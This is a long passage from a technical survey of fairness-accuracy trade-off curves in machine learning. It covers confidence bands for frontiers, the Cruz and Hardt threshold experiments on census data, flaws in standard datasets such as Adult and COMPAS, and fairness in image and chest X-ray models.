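The 95% guarantee applies to one value of λ that the developer chose before looking at the calibration data. It does not mean that the band contains the whole curve in 95% of samples, and it does not cover a λ that someone picks because its results look good.

Suppose a developer has 40 models with the same accuracy and the same true DP gap, which is the smallest possible. With an asymptotic interval like the one in the table, the upper limit on any one model's gap is too low in 1.25% of samples. If the developer instead reports the model with the smallest measured gap, and the 40 measurements are independent, the limit is too low in 40% of samples. Errors for models measured on the same people tend to be in the same direction, so the actual percentage would be smaller by an unknown amount.

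To bound the violation at a required accuracy ψ, Taufiq and colleagues propose finding a λ whose lower limit on accuracy is at least ψ. That limit comes from the calibration data, so λ depends on the data and the proof does not cover it. Sharma and colleagues, whose soft-label estimates have the same restriction, note that a union bound extends the guarantee to a grid of values fixed in advance.

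The grid works here too. To cover 40 values of λ at once, the bank allows each a fortieth of the total error probability. With 1,000 cases, this widens the Hoeffding margins by only about 40%, from 0.043 to 0.061 for accuracy and from 0.209 to 0.284 for the gap. Because the frontier is monotonic, each of the 40 upper limits on the gap also applies at every lower accuracy. Together they form a staircase that lies above the *entire* frontier in at least 95% of samples, so the bank can pick any accuracy after seeing the results. Alternatively, it can choose λ on one half of the calibration data and compute the interval on the other half.

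### When most group labels are missing

To compute any of these intervals, the bank must know which group each person belongs to, and often it knows this for only a few people. One shortcut is to predict the missing group labels from other features. Suppose the groups are equal in size, with approval rates of 0.60 and 0.40, and the predictions are right for a random 80% of people in each group. The people predicted to be in the first group then have an approval rate of 0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.56, and the others have a rate of 0.44. The gap appears to be 0.12 instead of 0.20, and more data will narrow the interval around 0.12 without correcting the error.

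Taufiq and colleagues correct for this by adapting *prediction-powered inference*. They use the many records without group labels to compute an interval for the gap between predicted groups, and the few records with labels to compute an interval for the resulting error, which is the true gap minus the gap between predicted groups. Adding the two intervals gives an interval for the true gap. If each is a 95% interval, the sum is guaranteed at least 90% coverage.

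The confidence interval for the error comes from the bootstrap. Both gaps are computed from the same people, so when the predictions are mostly right, the gaps rise and fall together across resamples and their difference barely changes. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to each gap separately would ignore this correlation and give a wide interval even for perfect predictions.

They tried this with 50 labelled cases and 2,000 to 2,500 unlabelled ones. When the predictions were less than 90% accurate, the shortcut produced bands that missed parts of the curves measured with the true labels. The corrected bands were wider and contained those curves. But with 50 labelled cases and 90% accuracy, the correction depends on about five wrongly predicted cases, which is very few for a method that is only reliable in large samples.

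### Intervals for the frontier of group errors

Economists who plot one group's error against the other's construct confidence intervals differently, without starting from a trained fair model. In *Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, Yiqi Liu and Francesca Molinari use the fact that the achievable pairs of errors form a convex set once lotteries are allowed. A convex set is fully described by its *support function*, which gives how far the set extends in each direction. With the signs reversed, this function gives the lowest weighted sum of the two errors that any rule can reach for each choice of weights.

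The second invented bank, which had better records on group a and could not use group membership, is an example. Its lowest possible errors are 16% in group a and 34% in group b. With equal weights, the lowest possible sum is therefore 0.50, so every achievable pair lies on or above the line where the errors add up to 0.50. Weights can also be negative. The lowest possible value of group b's error minus a quarter of group a's is 0.30, and the bank reaches it everywhere on the straight line from 16% and 34% to 40% and 40%. That line is the part of the frontier where both groups' errors rise as the difference between them shrinks, and it can't be found by minimizing an ordinary weighted average of errors, without negative weights.

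For given weights, the best rule picks the decision with the lower expected weighted error for each set of features. The support function is therefore a simple average over people, and estimating it doesn't require a search through rules. Liu and Molinari first use regression to estimate the expected error of each decision given the features, then take the average.

They prove that the errors in this estimate, for all weights at once, approach a known random process as the sample grows, so their results can cover many points on the frontier together. They use this to test whether a given rule is on the frontier and whether leaving out a feature, such as group membership, is ever optimal. They also derive a confidence interval for the distance between a rule and the fairest point on the frontier.

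This method has no Δ(h), but its regression carries a similar risk. If the regression misses or exaggerates patterns in the features, the estimated frontier will be in the wrong place. The theory therefore assumes that the regression becomes accurate quickly enough as the data grow. It also assumes that few people are close calls. This second assumption fails when features take only a few values, as at both invented banks. Liu and Molinari suggest adding a little random noise to such features, which loses some information but can move the frontier by as little as one likes.

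In the 2024 draft by Liu and colleagues, fairness had to be the difference between the same two errors. They have since extended the method to allow separate measures of accuracy and fairness, so that it covers demographic parity, and to give a confidence set for the frontier itself. These guarantees are also for large samples, and neither draft includes a figure for a bank with 1,000 records.

### Who bears the estimation error

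Fallah and colleagues ask what happens to each group when a planner aims for a point on this frontier but has to estimate the model from limited data. They study linear regression with squared error, where both groups share one set of coefficients.

A one-feature example shows the main result. Suppose the best coefficient is 1 for group a and 0 for group b, the feature varies equally in both groups, and the planner cares equally about both. The best compromise is 0.5, which adds 0.25 to each group's squared error. Now suppose the estimate from a particular sample is 0.6.

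| Coefficient | Added error, group a | Added error, group b | Average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (best compromise) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| 0.6 (estimated) | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.20 |

The average has hardly moved, while the difference between the groups has grown from zero to 0.20. Fallah and colleagues prove that this is typical. The planner's weighted error grows only with the square of the mistake in the coefficients, because the intended coefficients minimize that error. Each group's error changes in direct proportion to the mistake, up for one group and down for the other. In large samples, under some simplifying conditions, a given group has close to an even chance of ending up better off than the planner intended. A developer who checks only overall accuracy could easily miss these changes in the groups' errors.

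Even averaged over many samples, the harm can differ between groups. If the feature's standard deviation is 2.5 times as large in group b, the same mistake in the coefficient adds on average 6.25 times as much to that group's squared error. Group b's error rose by more even in simulations with 30 people from each group. When the feature varied equally in both groups, their errors rose by roughly the same amount, even though one sample was larger.

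### Dividing a sampling budget

How many records to collect from each group depends on what the planner already knows. A lender may have application forms from everyone but repayment records for only a few. It then knows how the features vary in each group, and only has to learn how they predict repayment. In the simplest version of the model, the best split is

n_a / n_b = (ω · σ_a · ρ_a) / ((1 − ω) · σ_b · ρ_b)

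where ω is the weight on group a's error, σ measures how unpredictable outcomes are within a group, and ρ measures how much the features vary. With equal weights and equally variable features, a group whose outcomes are twice as noisy should supply two thirds of the records. In a simulation, the formula recommended taking 73% of the sample from one group, and the best share turned out to be 71%.

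A lender without those application forms could also combine the groups' best coefficients wrongly, even if it knew them exactly, because the right compromise depends on how much the features vary in each group. The resulting loss grows with the square of the distance between those coefficients. It is smallest when the lender samples the groups equally, so the more the coefficients differ, the closer the lender should come to equal samples, even if it cares more about one group.

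An even split also helps with calibration data, because it narrows the interval around the DP gap. If the bank with 1,000 cases took 500 from each group instead of 200 and 800, the direct Hoeffding margin for the gap would fall from 0.117 to 0.094. The bank would then have to weight the groups by their true shares of the population when computing accuracy.

Fallah and colleagues also cover a planner who fits models for many weights and chooses among them afterwards. With high probability, the fitted models' true errors are close to the intended ones for every ω at once. The distance is at most a constant times the sum, over the two groups, of

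√((d + ln(8/δ)) / n_g) + (d + ln(8/δ)) / n_g

where d is the number of features, n_g is the number of records from the group, and δ is approximately the chance that the bound fails. With 15 features, a δ of 0.05, 10,000 records from one group and 400 from the other, the smaller group accounts for about 85% of this sum, so more records from the larger group would hardly help. The constant depends on unknown facts about the population, which means that a planner can use the formula to decide where to collect data but not to draw a band. It also concerns squared error in linear models. For logistic regression, Fallah and colleagues show only that the same uneven effects appear to a first approximation, and they leave sharper results for other kinds of model to future work.

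## Curves measured on tabular data, and one method run on four datasets

Taufiq and colleagues applied the same procedure to two tabular datasets about people, one set of photographs and one set of online comments. For each dataset, they trained YOTO networks and set aside 10% of the records for calibration. They drew 95% bands around 12 curves, one per dataset for each of DP, EOP and EO.

| | Adult | COMPAS | CelebA | Jigsaw |
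|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records | 48,842 people | 6,172 defendants | 202,599 photographs of celebrities | 107,106 comments |
| Positive label | Earns over $50,000 a year | Reoffends | Is smiling | Is toxic |
| Groups | Men, women | African American, all others | Men, women | Comments that refer to men, comments that refer to women |
| Model | Logistic regression | Logistic regression | Small image network | BERT, a pretrained language model |
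| Calibration records | About 4,900 | About 620 | About 20,300 | About 10,700 |
| Shape of the curve | Gradual rise | Gradual rise | Sharp rise above 90% accuracy | Near-zero violation at little loss of accuracy |

The curve shapes for Adult, COMPAS and CelebA are those under DP. On CelebA, a developer who gives up the last few points of accuracy can avoid much of the gap, while the same loss of accuracy on Adult and COMPAS reduces the gap less.

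Base rates by group would help explain these shapes, but Taufiq and colleagues do not list them. In Zhao and Gordon's version of Adult, 31% of men and 11% of women have high incomes. In *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness*, Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo give overall rates of 25% for Adult and 46% for COMPAS, where 51% of the defendants are African American. A rule that flags nobody has no DP gap and is 75% accurate on Adult and 54% accurate on COMPAS, so the DP curves must be zero up to those accuracies.

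Several causes discussed earlier could produce the other two shapes. CelebA's curve would be steep at the top if the photographs hardest to classify were close calls and were unevenly split between men and women. Jigsaw's curve would stay low if comments about men and about women were toxic at similar rates, or if toxic comments were so rare that any accurate model flagged few comments about either group.

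For Adult and COMPAS, the model itself may be the explanation. The logistic regression computes a score s for each person, and the penalty weight λ affects only the scale and shift that YOTO then applies, giving γ(λ)·s + β(λ). The model predicts a positive label if this result is above zero, which for positive γ means that s exceeds −β/γ. Changing λ therefore moves a single cut-off for everybody without changing how the model ranks people. On Adult, such a model can close the gap by raising the cut-off until it predicts no positives, which lowers accuracy from about 0.85 to 0.75, and a drop that long would look gradual.

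Other methods narrowed the gap on Adult with far less loss of accuracy. Zhao and Gordon's network, for example, removed most of it while losing 0.9 points. The fixed ranking may also be why separately trained models, which can rank people differently for each λ, beat YOTO on Adult under DP and EO. So the gradual rise on Adult is at least partly due to the procedure.

The precision of the estimates also differs between datasets. COMPAS has about 620 calibration records, so its standard errors are roughly 2 percentage points for accuracy and 4 for the DP gap, and the estimated curve could miss a bend in the true one. On CelebA, the standard error of accuracy is about 0.2 points.

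Four datasets are too few to tell whether a curve's shape comes from the kind of data or from the particular dataset. Only one contains images and only one contains text. The two tabular datasets also share a type of model that is not used on the other two, so the choice of model could also affect the shape. Separating these influences would require running the same models on many datasets of each kind.

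### Eleven thousand models

Cruz and Hardt (2023) came close to doing that for tabular data in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*. They trained 1,000 models on each of five prediction tasks from the US Census Bureau's 2018 American Community Survey (ACS).

| Task: predict someone's | Records | Accuracy of the most accurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 1.6 million | Not stated |
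| Commuting time | 1.4 million | 0.713 |
| Public health insurance | 1.1 million | 0.808 |
| Change of address | 0.6 million | 0.770 |
| Employment | 2.3 million | 0.831 |

The groups were White, Black, Asian and other. The fairness violation was the largest difference in true or false positive rates between any two groups, a stricter version of EO than the average Taufiq and colleagues used.

The 1,000 models came from 20 algorithms with 50 random settings each. Four of the algorithms had no fairness method: logistic regression, neural networks, random forests and gradient boosting machines (GBMs), which build a series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before. The other 16 combined these four with five fairness methods. Two of the methods alter the data before training, and three, including the reductions method described earlier, build a constraint into training.

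Cruz and Hardt asked whether any of these methods beats the simplest one, training an accurate model and then adjusting its thresholds by group. They argued that earlier comparisons were flawed because researchers often compared a fairness method built on a strong model with thresholds on a weaker one, and often compared a partly fair model with thresholds that met EO exactly.

To fix the first fault, Cruz and Hardt chose group thresholds for every trained model, fair or not, that maximized its accuracy with no limit on the gap. They call this *unprocessing*. It shows how good a model's scores are once the fairness constraint is removed. They then picked the model with the highest accuracy on validation data, regardless of fairness.

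To fix the second, they adjusted that model's thresholds for every permitted violation, in steps of 0.01. In each group, a threshold produces a false positive rate and a true positive rate. These pairs trace a curve, and lotteries between thresholds fill in the area beneath it. They used linear programming, a standard optimisation method, to choose the point for each group that minimises overall error while keeping all the points within the permitted distance of each other. Under exact EO, all groups must share one point, which can force every group but one to use lotteries. In one of their examples, permitting a difference of 0.05 made lotteries unnecessary.

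On all five tasks, thresholds on that one model matched or beat the other models at every level of violation, within 95% confidence intervals. The result held when Cruz and Hardt repeated the experiment with only White and Black people, and on the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey (MEPS), where the task is to predict who will use medical services at least ten times in a year. In total, they ran 11 experiments with 11,000 models.

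The chosen model was always based on a GBM, but on three of the five ACS tasks its scores came from a kind of model normally trained for fairness. Cruz and Hardt suggest that such methods may do well partly because they use far more computing time. One constrained method took about ten times as long to train as a plain GBM. On the income task, models trained under a fairness constraint ended up among the ordinary models after unprocessing. The constraint had apparently changed the thresholds a lot, with little effect on the scores.

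This is the best available evidence on how to trace a tabular curve under EO, but it does not prove that the curve is the true frontier, because all 1,000 models could share a weakness and the comparison covered only methods with usable public code. It also did not test DP. The winning rule uses each person's race to make decisions, which would be hard to defend in US lending. Methods that act during training can avoid this. The base model also matters. Taufiq and colleagues tried a threshold method on Adult and it did poorly, but they had not first searched 1,000 models for the best scores.

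In the two-group experiments, the curves also varied between tasks, even though all five tasks used the same survey, year, groups and list of algorithms. On the income task, the most accurate model had a violation of 0.16 between White and Black people. On the other four tasks, the most accurate model's violation was below 0.1. For employment and change of address it was below 0.01, so giving up accuracy could reduce the violation very little. The trade-off found on one task may therefore not hold for tabular data in general.

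The violation on the income task was 0.16 with two groups and 0.38 with all four. The violation is the largest gap between any two groups under EO. Two groups have two gaps, while four groups form six pairs and so have twelve. A curve for two groups can make a model look fairer than it is because it leaves out the people the model treats worst.

### Why tables suit the threshold method

Tabular datasets usually have few features (about 14 in Adult and 52 in COMPAS), while a photograph has thousands of pixels. With hundreds of thousands of records, a GBM can learn most of what so few features reveal about the label. Hardt and colleagues proved in 2016 that if a model's scores are close to the true ones, group thresholds on the model's scores come close to the best possible EO rule. Cruz and Hardt think GBM scores on their data are close enough for this theorem to apply. Woodworth and colleagues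 had constructed cases in which such thresholds do worse than the best possible rule, but Cruz and Hardt found none among the 11,000 models.

Weaker scores give a worse curve. In Cruz and Hardt's experiments, no model based on logistic regression reached the region of high accuracy and low violation on the income or health insurance task. Taufiq and colleagues used logistic regression for Adult and COMPAS, so their curves may be well above the best achievable on those datasets. Their upper limits would still be valid, but their lower limits for logistic regression do not apply to GBMs.

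Curves measured on small datasets are less certain. MEPS has 49,075 records, of which Cruz and Hardt used 23,380 for training, and its confidence intervals were the widest in their study. They point out that the best model's scores may also be further from the true ones when there are fewer records to learn from.

Tables often record group membership as well. Census survey respondents state their race and sex, so a researcher can measure the gap directly and set a threshold for each group. For photographs and comments, somebody usually has to label the group afterwards.

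Curves on tabular data take little time to trace. Taufiq and colleagues needed about 4 minutes to train one model on Adult, a tabular dataset, and 310 minutes on Jigsaw, a text dataset. Training forty separate models would therefore take under three hours on Adult and almost nine days on Jigsaw. YOTO saves a lot of time on text but not much on tables, where a developer has time to train many models and keep the best. Once a model has scored everyone, solving the linear program usually takes a few seconds.

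### What 2% of accuracy buys

Pérez-Peralta and colleagues measured trade-offs on German Credit, Adult and COMPAS with models that smooth the data across similar people or across groups. On German Credit, with applicants divided by age, giving up 2% of accuracy cut the DP gap by nearly half. When they also aimed for similar people to receive similar scores, the gap fell by only a third. The near-halving is consistent with their detailed results, in which an ordinary logistic regression was 79.3% accurate with a gap of 0.263 and one of their models was 77.6% accurate with a gap of 0.131. Each gap varied by 0.03 to 0.04 between training runs.

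On Adult, giving up 2% of accuracy halved the gap, but the same paper also reports that, with the similarity goal included, giving up 4% reduced it by only a third. Adding a goal does not remove any of the available models, so the two trades must start from different points, and the percentages are hard to interpret without knowing those points.

Three of the five new models selected for Adult were between 72.8% and 73.8% accurate, with gaps of only 0.017 to 0.035. A rule that flags nobody would be more accurate than all three, at about 75%, and have no gap. A curve for Adult should include that point.

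The COMPAS results look much worse, since halving the gap meant losing nearly 33% of accuracy. About 30 points of that loss come from the method rather than the data. The logistic regression was 95.5% accurate with a gap of 0.10. A developer could halve that gap by randomly choosing 5% of one group and switching their decisions in the direction that narrows it. This would change the outcome for about 2.5% of all defendants, so accuracy would fall by at most 2.5 points.

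Rahman, Pan and Foulds, in *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework*, lost far less accuracy on COMPAS. They trained a small neural network with a penalty on the ratio between the groups' average predicted probabilities. The ratio rose from about 0.6 to 0.95, while accuracy fell only from 96.6% to 96.1%. The comparison is loose because a ratio of average probabilities can improve without the decisions changing much, but it suggests that the 33% figure has little to do with COMPAS.

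A more basic problem with both studies is that 95% accuracy is implausibly high for predicting reoffending from a defendant's file. Taufiq and colleagues compared their COMPAS curves at accuracies of 0.62 to 0.66, and the constrained method described in the first section started at 0.681. The most likely explanation is *label leakage*, meaning that some features contain information about the outcome that a court would not have when it decides. A column about a later arrest would cause this.

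Leakage changes the whole curve because it pushes almost every score close to 0 or 1. The curve then approaches that of a lender with perfect foresight, so EOP and EO appear easy to meet and even small reductions in the DP gap appear to require wrong lending decisions. A court that relied on this curve would misjudge how hard all three criteria are to meet.

Rahman and colleagues ran the same network on the other three tables. Accuracy without a penalty was 84.9% on Adult, 86.6% on MEPS and about 80% on German Credit. On Adult and MEPS, accuracy changed little under small penalties and fell noticeably under large ones, which is the pattern to expect when there are many close calls. On MEPS it rose slightly at first, so either the unpenalised network was not the most accurate one possible or the rise was chance.

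### Faults in the standard datasets

Ronny Kohavi and Barry Becker donated the Adult dataset to a public repository in 1996, according to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022). Its label depends on a $50,000 cut-off, and *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (2022) warns that fairness results are sensitive to the choice of cut-off.

To see why, suppose there are equal numbers of men and women, men's incomes are spread evenly between $0 and $100,000 and women's between $0 and $80,000, and a model predicts every income perfectly.

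| Cut-off | Men above it | Women above it | Accuracy lost in closing the DP gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 80% | 75% | 2.5 points |
| $50,000 | 50% | 37.5% | 6.25 points |
| $80,000 | 20% | 0% | 10 points |

The people, their incomes and the quality of the model are the same in every row. A researcher could make the trade-off four times as large just by moving the income cutoff. There is no practical reason to prefer one row to another, because no employer or lender has to decide who earns more than $50,000.

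Cruz and Hardt refused to use German Credit because it has only 1,000 records, the records date from 1973 to 1975, and coding errors make it impossible to recover each applicant's sex. The small size alone rules out a precise curve. A test set of 200 applicants would include about 30 from the younger group. With approval rates near 70%, the standard error of the DP gap would be about 0.09, so the reduction in the gap from 0.263 to 0.131 is less than 1.5 standard errors.

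Cruz and Hardt also refused to use COMPAS, citing label leakage and biased measurement. Removing the leaked features would fix only the leakage. The labels would still record only the reoffending that police detected, and the dataset would still cover few defendants.

Ding and colleagues proposed the five ACS tasks as replacements in *Retiring Adult* (2021). The income task has 1.6 million records, over 30 times as many as Adult. If a fifth of them are used for testing, the standard error of accuracy is below 0.1 percentage points, so a researcher can distinguish methods that would look identical on German Credit. The accompanying software covers many years and every state, so researchers can also check whether a curve from one place holds in another, which may depend on who lives there. *A Differentiable Rank-Based Objective For Better Feature Learning* (2025) reports that the income task's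 California data is 62% White, 17% Asian and 5% Black. A study of the two largest groups would therefore compare White and Asian people in California, but White and Black people in the country as a whole.

The income task keeps the $50,000 cut-off so that it can stand in for Adult, although inflation had lowered its real value by 2018. Researchers can now change the cut-off because the survey records each person's actual income. *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* drops it and predicts income in dollars, which avoids an arbitrary threshold but leaves no approvals to compare.

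More records do not make the tasks more realistic. Predicting income from a survey still doesn't decide anything about anyone, and if employers underpay one group, a model that reproduces their pay will count as accurate. Some of the new tasks are also poor tests of fairness methods. Cruz and Hardt advise against using the employment and change-of-address data with only two groups, because an ordinary model already has almost no gap between the groups.

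## Curves measured on images and text

A model receives a loan application as a short list of features that people chose, but a neural network has to build its own features from the pixels of a photograph or the words of a comment. Its lower layers turn each input into a list of numbers called a *representation*, and its last layer, the *head*, turns the representation into a score.

If a network represents a borderline photograph and an obvious one identically, no later adjustment, including a change of threshold, can separate them. The developer then has the same problem as the lender in Dataset A whose model output only whether a score was above or below 1/2. The representation therefore limits the curve that anyone can achieve by downloading a trained network and fitting a new head to it.

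Networks can also learn group membership without being given it. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained networks to find disease in chest X-rays, then froze the representations and fitted a simple model that could predict patients' age, race and sex from them. This information can help a group-blind rule, because the group-blind frontier approaches the group-aware one as features contain more information about the group. It can also do harm if the network uses group membership as evidence of disease. In five combinations of disease and group, models whose representations contained more information about the group had wider error gaps, with correlations from 0.59 to 0.82.

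### Penalties with nothing to act on

Large networks can fit their training data almost perfectly. If one classifies every training photograph correctly, its true positive rate is 1 and its false positive rate is 0 in both groups, so its EOP and EO violations are zero and a penalty on them has no effect. On new photographs, its true positive rate might be 0.9 in group a and 0.8 in group b, and nothing in training discouraged that gap.

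Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022), in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, put this in terms of noise, bias and variance, much as Chen and colleagues did for tabular data. A network that fits its training data has almost no bias. They also set noise to zero, because most image datasets keep only one label per picture, which leaves

gap ≈ |variance₀ − variance₁|

Setting label noise to zero is a convention. People disagree about how to label some images, as the CIFAR-10H votes show, and keeping one label per image hides that disagreement. Whether or not the noise is zero, a penalty on training errors cannot correct a gap that appears only on new data. A DP penalty can still reduce a gap in the training data, because even a perfect classifier can violate DP.

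Yet many methods that never check their errors on held-out data narrow EOP and EO gaps on new photographs. One way to narrow a gap is to make the model worse for both groups. For example, reversing a random quarter of the network's decisions would halve the gap in true positive rates by lowering them from 0.90 and 0.80 to 0.70 and 0.65.

Zietlow and colleagues found this pattern on CelebA, with men and women as the groups. They tested methods that oversample some groups, remove group information, add a fairness penalty or generate extra training images. Averaged over 13 attributes, every existing method lowered accuracy for both groups compared with an ordinary network. Strengthening one fairness penalty step by step narrowed the EOP gap and lowered overall accuracy, as expected in a trade-off. It also lowered accuracy for the worse-off group, which a plot of overall accuracy against the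 gap would not show.

Zietlow and colleagues call such models inefficient, meaning that another model could match their gap while serving both groups better. Their results only partly support this. As the second invented bank showed, making both groups worse off can be the most accurate way to equalise their errors. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) also says that levelling down is often the optimal way to satisfy a fairness measure while keeping as much accuracy as possible. Showing that a model is inefficient therefore requires producing the better model.

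Their own method generates new faces by blending existing ones that share an attribute, and concentrates on the group with the lowest accuracy on held-out data. With 10,000 training pictures, it raised the worse group's accuracy from 85.7% to 85.9%, but the EOP gap widened from 23.2 to 25.0 points. The method did better with four groups, formed by splitting men and women by whether they had the attribute. With 160,000 pictures, overall accuracy dropped by 1.6 points, but accuracy in the worst of the four groups rose from 61.7% to 68.1% and the EOP gap fell from 22.0 to 12.3 points.

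### Two limits for photographs

Dehdashtian, Sadeghi and Boddeti (2024), in *Utility-Fairness Trade-Offs and How to Find Them*, tried to estimate how accurate and fair an image classifier could be. They defined two curves. The *data-space trade-off* is the best a classifier can do from the photographs. The *label-space trade-off* is the best it could do if it also knew everyone's true label and group, so it depends only on how labels and groups are statistically related. The lender with perfect foresight would be on the label-space curve.

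The data-space and label-space curves divide the plot into three regions. A model can reach any combination of accuracy and fairness violation up to the data-space curve. Combinations between the two curves are "possible with extra data", and those beyond the label-space curve are impossible.

A perfect classifier has no gap under EOP or EO, so the label-space curve is flat at 100% accuracy and the impossible region is empty. Every combination of accuracy and fairness that a classifier cannot reach from the photographs alone therefore counts as "possible with extra data". That is too optimistic, because there may be no information that would settle every borderline case.

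To estimate the data-space curve, Dehdashtian and colleagues minimise

(1 − λ) · prediction loss + λ · dependence between representation and group

For EOP, they measure the dependence only among people with positive labels. Their method, U-FaTE, works as follows for each λ:

1. A standard image network, ResNet-18, turns each photograph into features.
2. With the network frozen, an exact formula finds the encoder that keeps as much information as possible about the label and as little as possible about the group, weighted by λ.
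3. With the encoder frozen, ordinary training adjusts the network towards the same goal. Steps 2 and 3 alternate, batch by batch.
4. A small classifier learns to predict the label from the finished representation, and its accuracy and violation give one point on the curve.

For the label-space curve, the network receives the true label and group as well as the photograph.

The estimated curve may be some way from the true frontier, in either direction. EOP requires only that decisions be equally favourable to people with positive labels, whereas U-FaTE tries to remove all information about the group from the representation of those people. This can discard useful information and make fairness look harder to achieve than it is. Dehdashtian and colleagues also estimated the curves from all the available records, with no separate test set. Because networks can fit their training data so closely,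 the curve may instead look better than any model could manage on new photographs. They acknowledge that the method is not guaranteed to find the optimum.

They first predicted high cheekbones in CelebA, with four groups defined by age and sex. They also predicted employment from a Washington State census table, with age as the sensitive attribute. Under EOP and EO, the data-space curve was about 20 points of accuracy below the label-space curve when they allowed a wide gap, and about 40 points below when they allowed a narrow one. By this estimate, meeting either criterion lowers accuracy by about 20 points, far more than in Cruz and Hardt's census experiments. The demand on the representation probably explains part of the difference.

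On FairFace, a set of face photographs, the task was to predict sex, and fairness was measured across seven racial groups. The results showed no trade-off. For EOP, the estimated accuracy was 96.2% with a gap of 0.3 points. Base rates probably explain much of this. A classifier that predicted every label correctly had a DP gap of only 3.1 points, so the share of women must be similar across the racial groups.

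They then compared more than 1,000 existing models with the curves. Over 900 were ordinary image networks, to which they fitted a logistic regression. Over 100 were CLIP models, which learn to match pictures with captions and can classify a photograph by choosing the description that fits it best. On CelebA, the CLIP models were inaccurate and all far from the data-space curve. The best ordinary networks reached the curve, but only at its unfair end, with EOP and EO gaps above 11 points and a DP gap above 20. On FairFace, most models were accurate, and CLIP models trained on the CommonPool picture collection tended to have narrower gaps and lower accuracy than those trained on the DataComp collection.

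Each of these 1,000 models contributes a single point. Dehdashtian and colleagues did not adjust thresholds by group or fit a fair head, so a model far from the curve may still have a representation that would allow a much better trade-off. Cruz and Hardt showed experimentally how much such adjustments can change a comparison.

A few networks on FairFace beat the data-space curve. Dehdashtian and colleagues attribute this to the extra images those networks were trained on. But more training data cannot move a frontier, so the more direct conclusion is that ResNet-18 had not reached the frontier.

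### From one hospital to another

Yang and colleagues drew their frontiers from far more models per task. They trained 3,456 networks on chest X-rays from a Boston hospital, one for each combination of four findings, four ways of grouping patients, six training methods, 12 settings and three random starts. For each disease, the fairness violation was the gap in the rate of missed cases, which equals the EOP gap. For "no finding", it was the gap in how often the model wrongly declared a sick patient healthy.

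Ordinary training produced gaps of up to 30 points between age groups. The model's miss rates for enlarged hearts differed by 20 points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100. Some methods that reweight groups or remove group information closed that gap with almost no loss of performance, so the frontier was steep, as it is at the accurate end of Dataset A.

The performance measure was AUROC, the probability that a random sick patient gets a higher score than a random healthy one. AUROC depends only on how a model ranks patients, so it can stay high while the scores become misleading as probabilities. That seems to have happened on the frontier for "no finding", where models with narrower error gaps had wider calibration gaps, with a correlation of −0.85 between the two for age groups. These models also had lower F1 scores, which combine precision with the share of cases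 found.

Yang and colleagues then tested the Boston models on X-rays from five other collections, in California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam. The models that performed best in Boston generally performed best elsewhere, but a model can keep its rank while performing worse. The systematic review *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* found that models lost up to 24% of their specificity, the share of healthy patients they correctly clear, at outside hospitals.

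Fairness carried over much less reliably. Of 16 combinations of finding and patient grouping, five had a negative correlation between the gap in Boston and the gap elsewhere, and three had a positive correlation below 0.5. The correlation was 0.98 for fluid around the lungs with patients grouped by age, but −0.50 for collapsed lungs with patients grouped by sex and race. In the second case, a hospital elsewhere that picked the fairest Boston model would tend to get one of the less fair models for its own patients. Models on the Boston frontier were often off the frontier in the new data.

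The arithmetic behind this is simple:

new gap = old gap + change in one group's error − change in the other's

In one example, a model trained on Californian X-rays wrongly cleared sick men and sick women at rates only 0.1 percentage points apart. On the Boston X-rays, the rate was 3.9 points higher for women and 0.8 points higher for men, which widened the gap to 3.2 points. A hospital cannot learn either of these increases by measuring the original gap more precisely.

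Yang and colleagues compared ways to choose a model before seeing a new hospital's data. Among models that performed satisfactorily, choosing the one whose representation contained the least information about the group led to narrower gaps at new hospitals than choosing the one with the narrowest gap at the original hospital. This is plausible, since a link between group and disease at one hospital may not exist at another. The evidence is weaker than the reported p-value of about 10⁻⁹³ suggests. They compared only 42 settings, too few for such a test to produce a p-value that small, so they apparently ran it on 1,000 resamples of those settings, and more resamples would have made the p-value even smaller.

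There is less evidence on race than on age or sex, because only one of the five outside collections records it. Race is often missing from large medical datasets. *Fair Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (Queiroz, Carlos and colleagues, 2025) lists 18 with more than 100,000 images. Nine of them record none of age, sex or race. Only three record patients' race, so a curve by race can't be drawn for the other 15.

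### Very small groups

Even a large medical dataset may contain few sick patients from a given group. *OxEnsemble* (Rystrøm, Fu and Russell, 2026) uses skin and eye images in which the smallest group had as few as 60 positive cases. If a model finds 70% of 60 cases, the standard error of that rate is about 6 percentage points, so a frontier measured on that group can't reliably distinguish a gap of 2 points from a gap of 4.

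Developers also need held-out data to correct a gap, since the gap in training data may be zero, but holding data back leaves even fewer examples of small groups to learn from. Rystrøm and colleagues train 21 small classifiers on top of one frozen network. Each uses a different part of the data for training and another part for enforcing the fairness condition, so every record helps train some classifiers and correct others. The classifiers make the final decision by majority vote.

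They mostly replace the gap with the *minimum recall*, the lowest true positive rate of any group, because a model that declares everyone healthy satisfies EOP perfectly. To have a recall of at least k on n new positive cases, a model needs a recall on m validation cases of about

k + z · √(k(1 − k)(1/m + 1/n))

where z is 1.645 for 95% confidence. With 60 cases in each set, a hospital that wants to find at least half of the sick patients has to aim for 65%.

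They summarised each curve by its average accuracy as the required minimum recall rose from 50% to 100%. On a dermatology dataset with groups by skin tone, this average was 67.7% for their method, 57.0% for the same kind of ensemble without a fairness condition and 51.3% for a single ordinary network. On HAM10000, a set of skin-lesion images, the three averages were much closer, at 71.1%, 69.8% and 65.7%.

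Other researchers have begun to compare whole curves instead of single models. Özbulak, Jimenez-del-Toro and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Multi-Objective Evaluation Framework* that a set of models gives a more stable picture of a method than any one model. They score each set on how close its points are to the best known points, how many points it has and how widely they spread.

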